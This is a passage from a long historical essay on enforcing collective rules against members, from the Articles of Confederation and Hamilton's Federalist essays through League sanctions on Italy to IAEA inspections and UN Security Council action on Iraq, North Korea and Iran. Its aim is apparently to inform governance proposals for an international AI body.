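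The last requisition before the new constitution did far worse. Congress asked for $3.8 million and collected $663 (Johnson 2005, *The Rise of the Righteous Anger*). New Jersey had by then refused to pay anything, arguing that its people already paid import duties on goods that came through New York and Philadelphia. Congress sent three delegates to plead with the legislature, which withdrew its refusal but did not approve the money.

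Some people dispute that requisitions failed. A speaker at New York's ratifying convention in 1788 thought they had raised perhaps as much as taxes would have, according to notes that ConSource has put online. *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism* (Sobel 1999) argues that the states paid a larger share of what Congress requested than taxpayers paid of what they owed the states or, later, the new federal government. Sobel may be right about the rates, but a tax office can pursue people who have not paid, while Congress could only ask the same legislatures again.

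It is puzzling that the states paid as much as they did. Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000) applies the reasoning behind the earlier example of the ten states and predicts that at most one state would contribute. Yet the states gave "sizeable resources", as he puts it in *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001), his reply to Sobel. They also withdrew the old paper dollars faster than Congress had required, according to *State Redemption of the Continental Dollar, 1779-1790*.

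Self-interest probably explains much of the states' behavior. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) examined quotas of soldiers and found that states mostly contributed when the army was protecting their own interests. That motive weakened after the war. Dougherty writes in *The History of State Compliance* (2000) that by then the states were better able to raise money but less willing to hand it over.

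### The import duty, the mutiny and Shays' Rebellion

In February 1781 Congress sought a 5 percent duty on imports, which would provide revenue that did not pass through the state treasuries. Its resolution, reprinted in the Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015), could only recommend that the states "pass laws" granting it that power. Rhode Island refused, Virginia withdrew its consent, and the plan had failed by December 1782.

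Congress tried again in April 1783 with more cautious terms, set out in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), an edition of the original text. The duty would last 25 years and pay only for war debts. Each state would appoint the collectors in its own ports, but only Congress could dismiss them, and if a state appointed nobody within a month, Congress could do so itself. This arrangement would have given Congress a small executive. But the plan needed every state's agreement, and by 1786 only New York, which had a profitable import duty of its own, was still holding out. New York insisted on keeping control of the collectors, which Congress would not accept.

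Congress also considered charging states 10 percent a year on overdue quotas, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. A state that ignored its quota could have ignored the surcharge too.

Congress could not protect itself and depended on its host state for safety, as the Frankfurt deputies did in Stuttgart. On 21 June 1783 some 300 soldiers demanding back pay surrounded the State House in Philadelphia, where Congress and Pennsylvania's executive council both met. Congress asked the council to call out the state militia. The council declined because it doubted that the militiamen would turn out against fellow soldiers who had not yet hurt anyone. The delegates walked out past the soldiers unharmed and moved to Princeton, New Jersey. Citizendium's *Articles of Confederation* records that they went on to Annapolis, Trenton and New York over the next two years. The framers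 of the new constitution remembered the episode and gave the federal government a district outside any state.

In 1786 indebted farmers in western Massachusetts, led in part by the former army captain Daniel Shays, began closing courts to stop lawsuits over debts and taxes. Congress had an arsenal nearby at Springfield. In October it voted to raise 1,340 more soldiers, officially for the western frontier, and asked the states to pay for them. The states sent hardly any of the money. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) conclude that the states had enough to fund a national army and chose not to. Massachusetts borrowed from merchants to pay its own militia, which defended the federal arsenal and put down the rebellion.

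The case clearly shows that Congress was helpless. It is weaker evidence that the union needed a national army, since Massachusetts put down the rebellion without one. But the rebellion alarmed property owners across the country and ended only a few months before delegates met in Philadelphia in May 1787 to revise the Articles.

### Why not use force against the states?

The obvious remedy was to let Congress coerce a state that defaulted. James Madison, a young delegate from Virginia, had helped draft an amendment in March 1781 that would have given Congress this power, but Congress never adopted it. He thought a few warships stationed off a state's ports would be enough, because the loss of trade would soon change the legislature's mind.

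By 1787 Madison had decided that a union resting on voluntary compliance could not work. He thought that even states willing to pay would hold back if they distrusted the others, as Mittal and colleagues explain. Madison did much to prepare the Virginia Plan, which opened the convention's debates. The plan still included a power "to call forth the force of the Union" against a member that failed in its duty. Two days after the plan was introduced, Madison asked the convention to postpone the clause. He said that the more he thought about force, the more he doubted that it was practical, just or effective when used against a people collectively. A state under attack, he argued, would take it as a declaration of war and would probably consider itself released from the union. The delegates dropped the clause without a dissenting vote. A rival plan from the smaller states revived the idea in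 June, and the convention rejected that plan too.

Alexander Hamilton made the full argument that December in two newspaper essays, which he signed Publius, a pen name he shared with Madison and John Jay. The core of it, as Publius, in *The Federalist 15*, presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A law must carry a penalty for disobedience, or it is only advice.
2. Penalties can come from courts and their officers, or from an army.
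3. Courts and officers can act only on individuals. A court may pass sentence on a state, but only an army can carry it out.
4. If a union addresses its laws to states, every breach must therefore lead to war or go unpunished.
5. A union that wants to govern must address its laws to individuals.

In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton explains why war on a defaulting state is no solution. Several states will usually be in default at once, and they will band together. A large state can win over its neighbours or find a foreign ally. An army strong enough to control the large states would cost more than the union could pay and, if raised, would soon produce a military despotism. It would also be hard to tell a state that would not pay from one that could not. The states that had paid would rather stop paying than fight, and once all were in default, none would be punished.

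Hamilton then considers the objection that a hostile state could also obstruct federal officers, which would lead back to war. He replies that failing to act is very different from actively resisting. When a measure needs a state law, the legislature can defeat it by doing nothing, or by passing a weak law and pleading hardship. But when federal law applies directly to citizens, the legislature has to break the law openly and needs the support of judges and the public, so state leaders will seldom risk it.

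This reply seems to me the best part of the argument, because it explains how a change of legal form can alter what governments do even when the balance of armed force stays the same. The second step is more doubtful because it leaves out exclusion, which Hathaway and Shapiro describe. Exclusion can hurt a state without the use of an army or a court order against any individual. It mattered little in the 1780s, when Congress had few benefits to withhold, but it matters for bodies that control money or access to a market.

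### The new federal government

The Constitution followed Hamilton's reasoning closely. Congress could now tax people and goods directly, regulate trade and raise an army. A president and his officers carried out the laws, and federal courts heard cases under them. Federal law became the supreme law of the land, and state judges had to apply it over conflicting state law. This resembles what European Union lawyers later called direct effect. Madison had wanted more, including a congressional veto over state laws, but the convention refused and left conflicts between state and federal law to the courts.

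The table compares the five steps under the two systems.

| Step | Requisition under the Articles | Federal tax after 1789 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the rule | Congress | Congress |
| Detects a breach | Congress's treasury, from its accounts | Federal tax officers |
| Declares it | Congress | A federal court |
| Decides the response | Congress, which could only ask again | The court, or the president if resistance is too strong for it |
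| Carries it out | The defaulting state itself | Federal marshals, then militia under federal command |

Revenue rose quickly. In 1792 the federal government took in about $3.7 million, mostly from import duties. That was more than the states had paid Congress in the almost four years before mid-1786. Customs officers had only a limited number of ports to watch, and a merchant who wanted several months to pay a larger sum had to give a bond on which the government could sue him.

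### The Whiskey Rebellion

The tax on distilled spirits that Congress passed in 1791 was much harder to collect. Farmers in western Pennsylvania made whiskey from grain that was too bulky to carry over the mountains, and many refused to pay. Some attacked the collectors. In July 1794, after a federal marshal began serving summonses on distillers, armed men burned down the house of John Neville, the region's chief tax inspector.

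The federal government had a small regular army, but most of it was fighting Native American nations in the Ohio country, so the government needed the state militias. An act of 1792 let the president call on them once a federal judge had certified that the resistance was too strong for courts and marshals. Justice James Wilson of the Supreme Court did so on 4 August. Pennsylvania's governor, Thomas Mifflin, wanted to leave the matter to the state's courts and doubted that his militia would obey, much as the state's council had doubted in 1783. But this time the decision was not the state's, and President George Washington offered the rebels an amnesty and called up nearly 13,000 men from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. The resistance had collapsed by the time they arrived. Juries convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both.

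The soldiers were militia, the kind of force that Pennsylvania had refused to call out for Congress eleven years earlier. The president now had the legal authority to summon them, pay them from federal funds and put them under a federal commander. He could also draw on four states at once, so one reluctant governor could not stop him.

The federal government still depended on the states to some extent. In 1812, during the war with Britain, the governors of Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island refused to supply the militia President Madison asked for. The whiskey tax also stayed hard to collect, especially in Kentucky, and Congress repealed it in 1802. The rebels of 1794 were private citizens, so the episode tested Hamilton's argument only in the easier case, where the state government did not join the rebellion.

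### How far the precedent reaches

The Americans had advantages that most international bodies lack. They had just fought a long war together, which left them with a common debt, a group of officers and politicians used to working across state lines, and a commander, George Washington, whom nearly everyone trusted. The war made a stronger union thinkable, but it was not enough by itself, since payments to Congress fell once it was over.

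The states also had something like a shared public. Most voters spoke English, lived under similar laws and read the same arguments in their newspapers. Hamilton's reasoning depends on this more than he admits, because a federal court order is of little use if local jurors and magistrates regard the court as foreign.

The states were also of moderate size relative to the whole. In the quotas Congress proposed in 1783, Virginia had the largest share, at 17 percent, followed by Massachusetts at 15. No American state could intimidate the rest as Prussia and Austria could in Germany.

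Finally, the states consented to the change. Elected conventions in each state voted on the Constitution, and it took effect once nine had approved it, which bypassed the unanimity rule that had blocked the import duty. Rhode Island stayed out until May 1790 and joined under pressure, shortly after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The bargain also required concessions to the slaveholding states, which could count three-fifths of their enslaved people towards their seats in Congress. Seventy years later eleven of those states left the union, with the support of their legislatures, their judges and much of their white population. Hamilton had conceded that no constitution could guard against such a conflict, and the federal government needed four years of war to bring those states back.

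## The League of Nations and Italy's war on Ethiopia, 1935–36

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1920 to keep the peace, and they gave it the structure Madison and Hamilton had argued against. Its rules bound governments, and other governments had to enforce them. In October 1935, Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. About fifty states imposed sanctions (penalties short of force, such as trade bans or asset freezes), but Italy conquered Ethiopia in seven months.

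### Article 16 and the resolutions of 1921

In the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to take serious disputes to judges, arbitrators or the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the outcome. Article 16 treated a member that went to war in breach of this promise as having committed an act of war against all the other members, which undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with its people immediately. The Council could only recommend what military forces each member should contribute, and nearly all its decisions had to be unanimous.

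The clause on trade, read literally, left members nothing to decide, because the breach itself triggered the duty to respond. The League's Assembly, where every member had a vote, soon weakened the clause by adopting resolutions on economic pressure on 4 October 1921 (reprinted by a New Zealand newspaper during the crisis of 1935; Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions*). Each member now had to "decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. The Council could give its opinion and recommend a joint plan and a starting date. Pressure could start mild and become stricter, and members were to cut off food for civilians only if all other measures were clearly inadequate.

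The Assembly meant this as interim guidance until members had amended Article 16, which they never did. The resolutions gave each government back the decision on how to respond. The founders of the United Nations later tried to correct this weakness by letting the Security Council bind UN members. The League also lacked several large economies. The United States had never joined, Japan had left, and Germany's withdrawal took effect on 21 October 1935, during the crisis.

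### The finding against Italy

In December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at Walwal, a group of wells that Ethiopia said was about 100 kilometres inside its border and Italy claimed for its colony of Somaliland. Ethiopia appealed to the League's Council in January 1935 and again in March. The Council postponed the matter while the two sides tried arbitration, and Italy used the time to ship an army to East Africa. Italy's delegate later told the Council that these forces were not secret, since officials checked them as they passed through the Suez Canal.

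The army crossed into Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Nobody needed inspectors to detect the breach. A committee of six Council members built its case mainly on Italy's own proclamations and war bulletins, and concluded on 7 October that Italy had gone to war in disregard of the Covenant. The committee's report is in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), a collection published by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs. The Council accepted it the same day, and Italy, as a party to the dispute, could not block the vote. On 10 October the Assembly's members agreed, apart from Italy, Austria and Hungary. (TWL Ethiopia's *League of Nations Sanctions* counts Austria and Hungary as abstaining, together with Albania.)

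The League had declared the breach within about a week. It could not order members to respond, so the Assembly recommended that they form a committee to coordinate their responses. Fifty-two states sent delegations, and a smaller group, the Committee of Eighteen, did much of the work. By 19 October they had agreed on five proposals, and the sanctions came into force on 18 November. The table shows the position at the end of January 1936, as the committee's experts reported it.

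| Proposal | Measure | Governments that accepted it | Governments that reported it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No arms exports to Italy | 52 | 50 |
| II | No loans or credit | 52 | 48 |
| III | No imports of Italian goods | 50 | 44 |
| IV | No exports to Italy of certain war materials | 51 | 47 |
| V | Help for members that lost trade | 46 | (not reported) |

National authorities had to carry all this out. Canada's government, for example, issued orders and then instructed its customs collectors. The sanctions had gaps. Austria, Hungary and Albania took no part, Switzerland did not ban Italian goods, and Argentina left the import ban to its parliament. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported that Poland accepted the sanctions but reserved the right to take delivery of warships Italians were building for it near Trieste. Goods made partly in Italy could still be imported if at least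 a quarter of their value came from work done elsewhere.

League members still complied far better than the American states ever did with their Congress. One reason was British pressure. In *Collective failure* (2024), the historian Bruce Strang argues that the British cabinet expected to lose the general election of autumn 1935 if it failed to support sanctions. Another reason is probably that most members traded little with Italy, so taking part cost them little. Haiti, an exception, sold 23 percent of its exports to Italy and later asked the other members for compensation.

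### The effect on trade and reserves

The sanctions damaged Italy's economy. Papers Past's *End of Sanctions* reports that the coordinating committee's Portuguese chairman told its meeting on 6 July 1936 that the participating countries had cut their imports from Italy by half. He estimated that Italy had also lost half of its gold reserve. One would expect a ban on nearly all Italian goods to cut imports by more than half, and exemptions for goods already paid for and for some existing contracts may partly explain why it didn't. Italy presumably spent some of the gold on the war. Exact figures are hard to get because Italy stopped publishing its trade statistics.

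The sanctions were meant to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, but they worked too slowly. Strang puts the time needed at roughly a year. In October 1935 a London financial newspaper estimated that Italy's gold and foreign credits might last 15 months (Papers Past's *Efficacy of Trade Ban*). That pace seemed acceptable because most observers expected a long war, and gradual pressure was easier on the countries applying it. But the Italians took Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, after five and a half months of sanctions. Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023), a review of Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, reports that British officials later concluded that Italy had kept its access to key commodities and finished the war before its reserves ran out.

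### Why Britain and France held back

The list of war materials in Proposal IV covered only goods exported mainly by League members. It left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel, which Italy needed badly but could also buy from the United States or Germany. On 6 November the Committee of Eighteen agreed to add such goods once an embargo on them could be effective. Later that month, newspapers expected an oil embargo by mid-December.

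Britain and France had the most influence over the League's response, and both wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. The three had agreed at Stresa in April 1935 to resist further German breaches of the peace settlement, and France also had an informal military alliance with Italy. An American diplomatic dispatch in the online archive ibiblio describes the British as more concerned about German rearmament than about any threat from the Italian dictator, Benito Mussolini. Hugh Wilson, the American representative in Geneva, recalled hearing "time and again" that sanctions must not drive Italy to desperation, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. Italy encouraged this fear. An American telegram from January 1936, published in the State Department's records, passed on a warning that an oil embargo would be an act of "unconcealed hostility" and would make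 Italy reconsider its position.

Most League members did bear their share of the burden, which was small, so the problem was somewhat different from that of the ten states that each leave it to the others to respond to a breach. The measures that might have decided the war would have put a much heavier burden on Britain and France, including the risk of an Italian attack, and these two governments had their own reasons to spare Italy.

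In December 1935, three weeks after sanctions began, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, drew up a peace plan that would have given Italy large parts of Ethiopia and economic control over more. French newspapers obtained and printed it. British voters had just re-elected a government that promised to support the League, and their outcry forced the cabinet to drop the plan and Hoare to resign. His successor, Anthony Eden, proposed oil sanctions on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked them. Five days later German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had demilitarised, and this gave France even more reason to want Italy's goodwill.

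By then Italy was winning. It had sent over half a million soldiers, and its aircraft dropped poison gas. The Italians defeated three Ethiopian armies in the north, then defeated the second line at Maychew at the end of March. Emperor Haile Selassie fled on 2 May, and Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. Poland stopped applying sanctions without waiting for the others, and the coordinating committee ended them from 15 July.

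Hamilton had warned that a strong state under pressure from its union could look for a foreign ally, and Italy soon aligned itself with Germany. In *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, the economic historian Cristiano Ristuccia calls this the worst possible outcome for Britain and France, because they had tried to keep the League and Italy as checks on Germany and lost both.

### Whether an oil embargo would have stopped the war

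The figures on oil stocks make it very unlikely that an oil embargo would have forced Italy to leave Ethiopia "within a week", as Mussolini claimed to Hitler in 1938, according to Hitler's interpreter. Many historians have also thought that an embargo would have forced Italy to retreat, because its army relied on aircraft, tanks and lorries.

The League's experts reported on the question on 12 February 1936. The American consul in Geneva summarised their findings in a telegram to Washington, *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*. They estimated that Italy used 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935, and thought it had enough in store or on the way for three to three and a half months. The war in East Africa used only 20,000 to 30,000 tons a month, at most about a tenth of Italy's consumption. Ristuccia cites the experts' estimate that Italy held at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes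 in December 1935. If the army had been given priority, it could have kept fighting for about two years on that oil.

An embargo would therefore have had to work by damaging Italy's economy until Mussolini gave up. If it had begun with the other sanctions on 18 November, stocks of that size would have run out in late February or early March, about two months before Addis Ababa fell. If it had begun when the experts reported, the stocks would have lasted until the middle or end of May, by which time Italy had won. An embargo begun in November might have worked somewhat faster than estimated here, because Italy was still building up its stocks that autumn.

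Much of the extra oil came from the United States. American oil exports to Italy rose from 348,091 barrels in the last five months of 1934 to 2,508,213 in the same months of 1935, according to *Italy and Abyssinia* in Hansard, the official record of the British parliament. The 1935 exports were roughly 340,000 tonnes, nearly a quarter of what Italy used in five months. From 1931 to 1934, the American share of Italy's imports was only about 6 percent, according to the Pahiatua Herald's *Italy's Oil Stocks* (1936). The experts therefore concluded that an embargo would be effective if the United States held its exports to their level before 1935. Otherwise, an embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder to buy.

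President Franklin Roosevelt had asked American companies to keep exports of war materials near their peacetime level, calling this a "high moral duty". But the law covered only arms, and Congress did not extend it to oil when it renewed the Neutrality Act in February 1936. American oil exports to Italy fell from 990,485 barrels in December 1935 to 170,655 in March 1936, according to Hansard (1936). The March figure was still more than twice the monthly average of late 1934, and a League embargo would have raised the price and given the companies a reason to sell more. Ristuccia thinks Britain and France could have won Washington over if they had wanted to, though he presents this as a personal opinion.

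Ristuccia also tried to estimate what wider sanctions would have done. He puts Italy's coal needs between November 1935 and June 1936 at about 11.0 million tonnes. Railway stocks, Italian mines and German deliveries would have provided 8.6 million, leaving Italy 22 percent short. But industry needed only 6.4 million, so the government could have covered most of the shortage by making households heat their homes less. Ristuccia concludes that Italy would have survived a coal embargo as long as Germany kept supplying it.

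His results on oil differ more between versions. The working paper found that an embargo by the League alone would have failed, and that even if the United States had limited its exports to "peacetime" levels, they might have been enough for Italy, depending on how Washington defined "peacetime". The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), concludes that an embargo could have succeeded if the United States had only kept its exports to those levels. The results differ mainly because the working paper modelled only crude oil, of which Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes in 1935, while the later article added fuel oil and refinery residues, which Italy used in much larger amounts.

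If the United States had also restrained its oil exports, an oil embargo imposed in November could probably have brought much of Italian industry close to a standstill by the spring. It is much less certain that Mussolini would then have called off a war he was about to win. Closing the Suez Canal would have been a surer way to stop him, because his army's reinforcements and supplies passed through it. The British Admiralty thought that closing the canal and blockading Italy would force Italy to submit, and Roosevelt later said that closing the canal would have been enough to stop the conquest. But closing it would have meant using force, and the League would have had to ask Britain to do so.

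## Nuclear inspectors and the UN Security Council

In 1945 the founders of the United Nations (UN) gave its Security Council the power to bind all members, which the League of Nations had lacked, and planned to give it armed forces on call. The Council never got those forces, so it still needs governments to carry out its decisions. Nuclear weapons have repeatedly tested this arrangement, and in these cases the Council can draw on a separate agency with its own inspectors. Many proposals for an international AI body are modeled on that agency.

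### Inspectors, Board and Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It does this through accounting and inspections, known as safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. An American plan of 1946 would have gone much further by giving an international authority ownership of the material, but it failed long before the NPT took effect.

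A state first declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh it, attach seals and install cameras. They also take dust samples, which can reveal undeclared work. The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a state could quickly turn material into a bomb, the agency aims to detect a loss within a month, so that other countries have time to react. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

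If inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Thirteen have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the other members elect the remaining 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Board can declare a state in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto. The Board "shall report" the matter to the Security Council under Article XII.C of the agency's statute. But it has a good deal of freedom over when to do so (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026).

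The Council then decides on a response. If it chooses sanctions, each member state has to apply them at home and tell the UN how it has done so. The IAEA itself can only end technical assistance, ask for equipment back and suspend a state's membership rights, which would not deter a government determined to get a bomb.

### The forces the Charter planned

The UN Charter offers the Council two kinds of response. Article 41 covers sanctions. Article 42 lets the Council use air, sea or land forces if sanctions would be inadequate, and the next five articles set out where the forces would come from:

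- Under Article 43, all members promise to make troops, facilities and rights of passage available when the Council calls for them. Each member would negotiate the details with the Council and then ratify the agreement.
- Article 44 lets a member that has no seat on the Council take part in decisions about the use of its own troops.
- Article 45 requires members to keep air force units ready for immediate joint action.
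- Articles 46 and 47 give the planning to a Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the Council's permanent members or their representatives.

This would have come fairly close to independent enforcement. Governments would have kept their soldiers but promised them in advance, much like the ten states that each commit to paying 3 before any breach.

The committee began work in early 1946 and reported in April 1947 that it could not agree on several basic points. The United States wanted a force of about 20 divisions, with each power contributing whatever it could best supply. The Soviet Union thought 12 divisions were enough and wanted the permanent members to make identical contributions, which would have limited each of them to what the weakest could provide. It also wanted the troops stationed in their own countries and withdrawn soon after any operation, because it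 feared the force would become a pretext for American bases around the world. The committee gave up on the task in 1948. It still meets, but no state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

Instead, the Council has authorised willing states to fight. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so it had no delegate present to cast a veto. The Council recommended that members help South Korea and asked those that sent troops to put them under American command. Sixteen countries sent combat units, most of them small next to the American contingent. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do nothing more about the war.

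The Council used a similar method after Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. That November it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. An American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out in six weeks, without a UN commander or UN money. Such an authorisation permits states to act but does not oblige them to, so the Council can use it only when a capable state already wants to fight.

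Sanctions under Article 41 bind every member, but national officials and private firms carry them out. When the Council freezes a company's assets, it puts the company's name on a list. A bank in Singapore or Frankfurt then blocks the account because local law requires it to, and customs officers stop banned cargo for the same reason. For each set of sanctions, the Council normally has a committee of its own members to keep the list, and often a panel of independent experts to investigate evasion, but neither can seize a ship.

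### The veto

The Council has 15 members and needs nine votes to make a decision. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members, and any of them can block a decision by voting against it, though not by abstaining. They cannot veto procedural decisions, such as what to discuss.

Two votes on Iran in 2026 show this difference. In March, Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. In September, the Council voted 11 to 2 to keep a panel of experts on the Iran sanctions, with the same four states voting against or abstaining, but this time the two votes against were enough to defeat the proposal.

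The League had not let Italy block the finding against it, but the UN Charter is more lenient. It makes a party to a dispute abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself. The founders of the UN accepted this because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have joined otherwise, and because enforcing a decision against either would have meant another world war. Hamilton had made much the same point about using an army against a large American state.

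That defence of the veto is strong for the great powers themselves but weaker for their allies and customers, whom they can protect with it just as easily. Most of the trouble in nuclear cases has involved those allies and customers.

### Iraq after 1991

The inspectors who went to Iraq after its defeat in Kuwait had more force behind them than any others have had. They also had to make up for an earlier failure. Before the war, IAEA inspectors had checked Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same research centre.

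In April 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and everything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. Iraq could not sell oil freely again until it complied. The Council created a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for most of the work and gave the nuclear part to the IAEA.

Iraq resisted the inspections from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September an inspection team found papers on the design of a bomb, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraq backed down both times, facing a united Council and American aircraft within reach. In January 1993, after Iraq had, among other things, obstructed UNSCOM's flights, American, British and French aircraft bombed targets in the south. American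 cruise missiles also hit a factory that had served the nuclear programme.

Under this pressure Iraq gave up a great deal. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and the IAEA dismantled what was left of the nuclear programme.

By the late 1990s the Council was no longer united. France, Russia and China wanted to ease sanctions, which were causing great hardship to ordinary Iraqis, while the United States wanted to keep them. American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders. UNSCOM relied on American spy planes for much of its information, so it was badly placed to object. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew its staff. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq kept the weapons inspectors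 out for almost four years.

The inspectors returned in November 2002, after a unanimous resolution and as American troops gathered in the Gulf. UNSCOM's successor carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, told the Council that he had seen no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain invaded 13 days later, without the second resolution they had sought. In 2004 an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its stock of chemical weapons in 1991.

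Inspections backed by the threat of force had thus disarmed Iraq more completely than outsiders realised. But the states that supplied the force also decided when to use it, and they had no obligation to accept the inspectors' findings.

### North Korea from 1993

North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

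Inspectors detected North Korea's violation promptly, and on 1 April 1993 the IAEA Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States dealt with the crisis directly, and came close to war in June 1994. That October it agreed to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil for North Korea, which froze its plutonium plants in return. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, which held for eight years. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council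 again in February. The Council took no action for more than three years, and in October 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device.

The Council imposed sanctions after the test and tightened them as five more tests followed. By the end of 2017 it had banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood and capped oil imports. China voted for all of these measures. It accounts for more than nine tenths of North Korea's trade, so enforcement depends mostly on Chinese customs officers. They evidently stopped much of the trade at first, because North Korea's exports fell by more than four fifths in 2018. But North Korea kept its weapons, and Chinese enforcement later weakened.

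By 2023, according to Western and South Korean officials, Russia was itself breaching the arms embargo it had voted for, by using North Korean shells in its war against Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had been documenting such breaches. The sanctions remain in force, because lifting them would require a new Council resolution, which the United States could veto. But no UN experts now investigate who is breaking them. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN.

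### Iran and the return of sanctions

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed nuclear sites that the government had kept secret. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The permanent members still agreed about Iran, and the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

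The negotiators of the 2015 deal foresaw that Russia or China might use a veto to protect Iran, so they created a mechanism called snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and no other permanent member could stop it.

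Iran's present dispute with the IAEA began after inspectors found particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. The agency traced them to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain the particles. The Board said in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it would decide later when to report formally to the Security Council. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

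The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. An attack of that size takes long preparation, so the Board's vote is unlikely to have caused it. The bombing ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation.

Just before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally enrich it further before making a weapon. The IAEA thinks more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency has not been able to check this.

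Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, Iran International reported. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, including an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and asset freezes.

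Russia and China do not accept that this happened. They argue that Britain, France and Germany had broken the deal themselves, and that all UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently when the deal expired in October 2025. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported a further objection that the Europeans had skipped the deal's 35-day procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans had opened that procedure in January 2020, but it settled nothing. The objection has some basis, but most of the Council rejected it, and no court can decide the question.

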